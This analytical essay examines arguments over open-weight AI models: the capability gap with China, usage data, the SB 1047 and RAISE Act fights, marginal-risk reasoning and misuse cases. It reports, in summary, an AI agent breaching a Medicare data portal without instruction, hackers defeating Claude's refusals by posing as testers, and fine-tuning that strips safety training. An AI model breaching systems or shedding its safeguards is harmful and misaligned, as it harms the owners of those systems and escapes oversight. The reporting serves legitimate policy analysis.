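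Competition from China explains the releases better than the plan does. In March 2025, four months before the plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish an open model. In January, after DeepSeek's success with R1, he had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Amazon says its customers wanted control over their AI, and Lambert reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors these customers were worried about depending on China. Reflection has the clearest link to the government. It agreed in May 2026 to supply models to the Departments of Energy and War, but the government was acting as a customer. The plan may have reassured companies that the government would not punish them for publishing weights, but there is little sign that it caused any particular release.

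### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In mid-2025 Midha said that open models were at most six months behind closed ones, and that DeepSeek's R1 was released 26 days after OpenAI's o1. o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering.

The 26-day figure is wrong. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which Midha co-wrote, dates OpenAI's preview of o1 to 12 September 2024 and the full version to 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version. The preview is the fairer starting point because it showed competitors what was possible, and Raschka's method also puts R1 130 days behind. The true gap may be longer, since *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that no open model had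 fully caught up with o1 eleven months after the preview.

His six-month estimate has held up better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, these figures also roughly measure how far China is behind the United States.

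The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found larger gaps. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The choice of tests may partly explain the difference. GLM-5.2 matched one American model on cyber tasks but did much worse than that model on a programming test that CAISI had written. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's most recent measurement, in October 2026, covers only cyber skills and puts open models six to seven months behind.

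So Midha's figure is about right for general ability and too optimistic for some important skills. All these measurements leave out unreleased models, so the gap with the best systems inside American companies is probably greater.

China may find it easier to stay close than to overtake. In a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is a cheap way to copy abilities, but it works best when the other model is better.

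### What 100 trillion tokens show

For evidence of use, Midha can point to *State of AI*, which he wrote with a colleague from a16z and three people from OpenRouter, the model-routing service where he is a director. Aubakirova and colleagues counted the tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) in customers' requests and the models' answers, including reasoning steps, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They could see which model handled each request and how long the text was, but not the text itself.

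Open models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. The share handled by Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. But over the whole year it averaged 13.0 per cent a week, slightly less than the 13.7 per cent for open models from elsewhere.

The year's totals favour China much more. Among the ten largest developers of open models, the five Chinese ones handled 23.3 trillion tokens and the other five 10.5 trillion. DeepSeek alone handled more than twice as many as the open models of Meta, OpenAI and Google combined. One likely reason for the difference is that traffic grew during the year, so the later weeks, when Chinese models were popular, count for more. The national labels are imprecise. TNG, a German company, counts as non-Chinese with 1.1 trillion tokens, but its popular models combine versions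 of DeepSeek's.

The study calls OpenRouter's data representative, which is doubtful. The data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that have direct contracts with Anthropic, so closed models look less popular than they are. It also understates the use of open models, because it leaves out users such as a hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and they are more likely than a large bank to try a cheap new model.

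Token counts also don't measure the value of the work. The study found that role-play was unexpectedly popular, and a program that tries the same task repeatedly can use more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but DeepSeek's large token count does not disprove their point.

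Downloads also put China ahead in the use of open models, but by less than OpenRouter's figures do. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of model downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. Downloads include models that people run privately, which OpenRouter misses. But they are an imprecise measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and a single download may serve millions of customers.

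The House committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their report, dated 20 November 2026, found that Chinese open models were widely used across the American economy, though hard to track, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Ergo, which came out eleven days later, may change that.

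### Does use bring influence?

The OpenRouter study undercuts Midha's claim that early choices last for decades. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-model traffic. A year later no model had more than 25%, and MiniMax had gone from nothing to substantial traffic within three months. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that switching is easy. If developers can leave DeepSeek for Kimi within weeks, they can leave both for a good American model, which makes an American recovery more plausible.

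But OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since the service exists to make switching easy. The study also found that some early users stay with a model much longer than later ones. And the House committees' chairmen warn that companies can rename an adapted model and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to trace than Huawei equipment.

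## Do released weights put dangerous capabilities in the wrong hands?

Copies of American models are as hard to trace as copies of Chinese ones. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them, including criminals and foreign armies. Critics of open models call this a proliferation risk because a harmful capability may spread to people who could not otherwise get it, and nobody can take it back.

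### What a developer gives up

Monitoring requests and banning customers work only for a closed model, because both depend on the online service. The main safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

Safety training is easy to undo. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's model until it refused almost nothing, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo because anyone misusing the model has to supply the missing knowledge.

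Closed models can be misused too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. They had got around its refusals by posing as security testers. But Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims, and no company could have done that if the hackers had run an open model on their own machines.

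### Chinese military researchers and Llama

The best-known case of a rival using an American release is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built it on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called the project unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

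The case shows that a licence does not bind a foreign army, but it provides much less evidence of what the army gained. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had used the system. Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice president, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in ordinary training. Her comparison was a little unfair, since adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch.

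The example is also out of date. Chinese companies now publish stronger models than almost any American open release, so the PLA has little need for Llama. A new American model would help the PLA mainly if it were better than Moonshot's Kimi, which is the kind of model Midha wants America to publish.

### Midha against California's SB 1047

Midha responded to worries about misuse in June 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), he called AI models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases. He said bad actors might use them to attack faster and on a larger scale, but with the same methods as before, such as targeted phishing emails, deepfakes and misinformation. He therefore wanted "zero liability at the model layer", laws aimed at people who misuse models, and more public investment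 in AI for defence.

He compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. But carmakers must meet safety standards before anyone drives the car, and they must recall a car with a dangerous defect, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and test whether a model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. *SB 1047* extended this rule to modified versions, so a developer would have had to consider what others might do to its weights.

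Midha misdescribed the bill in several of his criticisms. He said developers had to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. As Lovely points out in *Lies and deception*, the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Midha's interviewer claimed that the bill would have treated a 1990s Macintosh G4 as a national security threat, and Midha called this "a great historical example". The bill counted the total calculations used in training, not a computer's speed. At a billion calculations a second, the Macintosh would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold.

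Midha was right that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. He expected better methods and cheaper computing to make the bill cover small developers, but they would probably have the opposite effect. Better methods reduce the calculations a given ability requires, and cheaper computing pushes the cost of a training run below $100 million, so the greater danger was that the bill would not cover capable models that were cheap to train.

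### The sponsor's reply and a16z's answer

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, accused a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator of spreading falsehoods. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said that start-ups fell below the cost threshold and that only someone who knowingly lied to the state could commit perjury. People harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, so this requirement did not ban open releases.

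a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter. It said that AI start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, though its evidence was that many had *raised* that much, which is different from spending it on one model. Its objection about modified models was better, because some of the bill's rules for them had no minimum cost. The letter also argued that company officers would have to swear to uncertain predictions about risk, and that their lawyers would respond by listing every conceivable danger. Making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes, so a16z saw little benefit in a new law.

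Amendments later that month addressed some of these objections. Legislators removed the perjury provision, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the proposed regulatory agency, though a smaller board remained. A company that modified someone else's model would become responsible for it only if it spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

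The hardest question for open models remained what strangers might do with the weights, which a developer has to judge before publishing them. Midha considered it unfair to hold the developer responsible for those strangers' actions. The bill's supporters could reply that only the developer can decide against release, and that criminal law comes too late if the first misuse kills many people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and did not accept Midha's view that the safety concerns were largely science fiction.

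### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. According to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025), it covered disasters that killed or injured more than 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, hold back unreasonably risky models and report serious incidents. Midha, still a general partner at a16z, wrote on X that it was a stupid state bill that would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead.

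His firm, a16z, backs the American Innovators Network, which signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A political fund backed by a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target.

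Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it closely matched SB 53, the transparency law California adopted in 2025 after SB 1047 failed. The similarity weakens Midha's complaint about fifty conflicting state laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them liable for what others do with their weights, so Midha largely got what he wanted on liability.

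### Marginal risk

Midha and his a16z colleague Martin Casado discussed a more careful version of the argument in an August 2025 podcast, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). This version concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do.

Suppose a criminal gang can find 20 usable software flaws a year with existing tools, and a new open model raises this to 22. The model's marginal contribution is two, even if it helped find all 22. If the gang could already have found 22 by using a closed model undetected, the marginal contribution is zero. If defenders use the new model to fix five of the flaws before the gang can exploit them, the release may reduce the harm.

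Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should identify a specific threat, establish the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added harm, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. Researchers might show, for example, that a model could explain something dangerous but not check whether a search engine could too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, cited their work in a letter opposing SB 1047, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

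Yet the original bill already contained a marginal-risk test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model's capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Accepting marginal risk as the measure therefore does not settle whether developers should have legal duties.

OpenAI applied a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated a well-funded misuser by training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was slightly ahead of existing open models on some tests, but it did not advance the frontier much.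 The test was good because it measured the model after an attempt to make it dangerous, but OpenAI itself designed and ran the test and decided what result would justify release.

That comparison included Chinese models. Once strong Chinese weights are public, an American model that is no better gives an attacker little extra help, and keeping it private mainly deprives legitimate users. By this measure, Amazon's Ergo was a fairly safe release in December 2026, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and stronger on most public tests.

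Critics object that developers can then use each release to justify the next. If five open models in a row each raise the gang's output by a tenth, that output rises from 20 flaws a year to about 32, although no single developer added more than three. American and Chinese companies can each point to the other's last release. The argument can justify an American model that catches up with China's, but it helps Midha least with the model he most needs to defend, one that takes a clear lead in dangerous skills, because its marginal risk would be large.

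### Do attackers gain only speed and scale?

Midha's 2024 description still fits much of what attackers do. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025, for example, stole passwords and data by familiar methods. But if a model does work that once required a skilled team, a small group can target thirty organisations at once, and the police can no longer assume that only a few groups have the necessary expertise.

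Midha was less accurate about autonomous agents. He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and none has. But he dismissed safety concerns as "largely science fiction", and by 2026 agents were breaking into real systems without anyone telling them to. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after a separate hack involving Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. OpenAI could stop these models because they were closed, but nobody will be able to pause every copy of an open model with the same fault. Epoch AI estimates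 that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills.

The evidence on biology is thinner. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose GPT-6 models could help design new proteins that attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. This ability is useful for medicine and far from a weapon, which would also require materials and laboratory skill. But a model that designs proteins is plainly more than a database, and Midha's list of phishing, deepfakes and misinformation does not include this ability.

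### The PHP flaws

Midha's preferred remedy, better defence, was tested in October 2026. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026). Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

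Defenders did better than attackers, partly because they searched for the flaws first. The hard part was getting millions of website owners to install the fixes before attackers worked out how to use the flaws. AI speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up maintenance at a small company, so attackers may gain the advantage once a flaw becomes known.

The researchers used closed models, so the episode does not show that defenders needed open weights, though a hospital that cannot send its code to an outside company may well need them. But the episode suggests that defenders could fix many flaws if they had a strong closed model for six months before similar weights became public. Such a delay would help less in biology, where nobody can quickly fix a weakness across the whole population.

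### Sexual images

The clearest documented harm from open models is sexual images made without consent, including images of children. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had already increased this risk. Before these models, a convincing fake took skill and time. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. It assessed about half of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal.

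*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, including variants of Stable Diffusion and of Black Forest Labs' FLUX. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of these variants, 96 per cent targeted women, and many had descriptions that signalled a sexual purpose. A person could make one from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home computer. The study does not show how many abusive images were made with FLUX.

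Black Forest Labs says it filtered sexual material out of the training data for FLUX.1 Kontext, a later model that edits images, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse images. These steps make misuse harder, but a user can still train the released model on the kinds of material the company removed.

Midha's approach of punishing misuse is more useful here. A 2025 American law, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Police can sometimes trace the person who posts an image. But the law applies only after someone has made the image, and victims have to find it before they can request its removal.

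### The letter of July 2026

The dispute over open models became national after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. On 20 July 2026 Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. Proposals included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have required a licence for American access, and making American companies that hosted the models liable for security breaches. Officials worried about innovation had blocked these plans, but PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes a shift towards procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure.

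Four days later, 25 organisations published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists a16z, Mistral and Black Forest Labs among the first signers. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter has no individual signatories, so Midha did not sign by name, but the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes an "AMP". This is probably his company, although the entry gives no other details.

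The signers conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find faults a single company would miss. They also warned that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which Midha has invested, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse,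 because criminals and terrorists rarely operate as legitimate American businesses.

Amodei wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He preferred to settle such questions by testing models before release.

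Amodei's denial is accurate, but his proposal would probably burden open models more than closed ones. If a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open model has to either build protection into weights that users can alter or keep the weights private. Amodei mentioned research into training methods that might make such protection possible. He also admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, with the Chinese Communist Party taking part, since an American test cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing its model.
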